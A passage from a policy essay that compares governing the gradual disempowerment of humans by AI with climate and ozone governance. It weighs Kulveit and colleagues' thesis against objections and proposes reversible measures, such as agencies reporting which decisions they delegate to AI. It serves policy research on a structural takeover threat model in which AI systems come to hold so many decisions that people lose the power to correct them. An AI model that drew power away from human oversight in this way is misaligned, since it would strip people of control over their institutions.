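Scientists can calculate a carbon budget because warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions. No comparable relationship connects labor's share of income, or AI's share of decisions, to a loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Researchers might get a first estimate from oil states by comparing how government responsiveness changed as the share of revenue from citizens fell. They would still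 have to show that revenue from AI affects governments in the same way as revenue from oil.

Governments also have less time to respond to AI. They adopted the two-degree limit 35 years after Nordhaus's 1975 working paper, and Britain sets its carbon budgets about 12 years ahead. Nobody can forecast with any confidence what AI systems will do that far ahead. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, delay is also more dangerous, because the people who would have to respond would be losing their power to do so.

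AI should be easier to govern in one respect, because far fewer companies build the most advanced models than emit carbon dioxide. Similarly, a few companies made most CFCs before the Montreal Protocol. This helps with dangers from the models themselves, but the loss of influence would come mainly from the employers, agencies and consumers who use the models, and they are as numerous as the farmers who use nitrogen. A government could restrict the developers instead, but that would restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

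Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can cooperate on structural risks. They say international norms need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, ways to monitor compliance and credible penalties. These requirements resemble the five conditions but don't include a rule for sharing the task. Governments still lack a common definition of gradual disempowerment.

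### Objections to the diagnosis and to early levers

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics may organize, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI. Nordhaus similarly criticized the early world models, which left out how prices respond to scarcity. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that competition will wear it down and that AI may make protest less effective. They give reasons why the counteracting loops might be weak, but have not compared their strength with the reinforcing loops. Jedlička doesn't measure the counteracting loops either, and expects that they could cause major social conflict, which would also be dangerous.

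Another objection is that little of this has happened. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), based on 177,000 tools that AI agents can use, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. This is a good reason to doubt how large the danger is, but the theory predicts a slow start. Experts take one of the danger's causes seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the average estimate of the chance that competition among AI developers or states causes catastrophic harm was 16.6 percent. The experts also rated risks assuming that governments and organizations took "pragmatic" countermeasures, but the survey described these so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies.

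*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists further doubts. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or a world run by AI might turn out to be good. The first is possible, but it assumes that people will still be able to act on AI's advice. Some AI-run futures may be good, but most people would presumably want to choose such a future rather than drift into it.

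80,000 Hours also considers it unclear what anyone could do, and recommends more research first. That uncertainty is the best argument against demanding policy instruments now. A government that adopted labor's share of income as its target might spend years defending a number that has little to do with influence, and any number leaves out part of the diagnosis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe nevertheless advise starting on norms and institutions while conditions are calm, so that leaders don't have to work out the procedure and the solution at the same time. Kingdon's work on policy windows supports this advice.

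The two positions are compatible if the early measures are easy to reverse. A government could require its agencies to report which decisions they delegate to AI, how often officials overrule it and how many people appeal. It could do this without a theory of disempowerment, and researchers would get data they now lack. The government would also need to say in advance how it would respond to particular findings, since listing a pandemic on Britain's risk register did not ensure that the country was ready for one.
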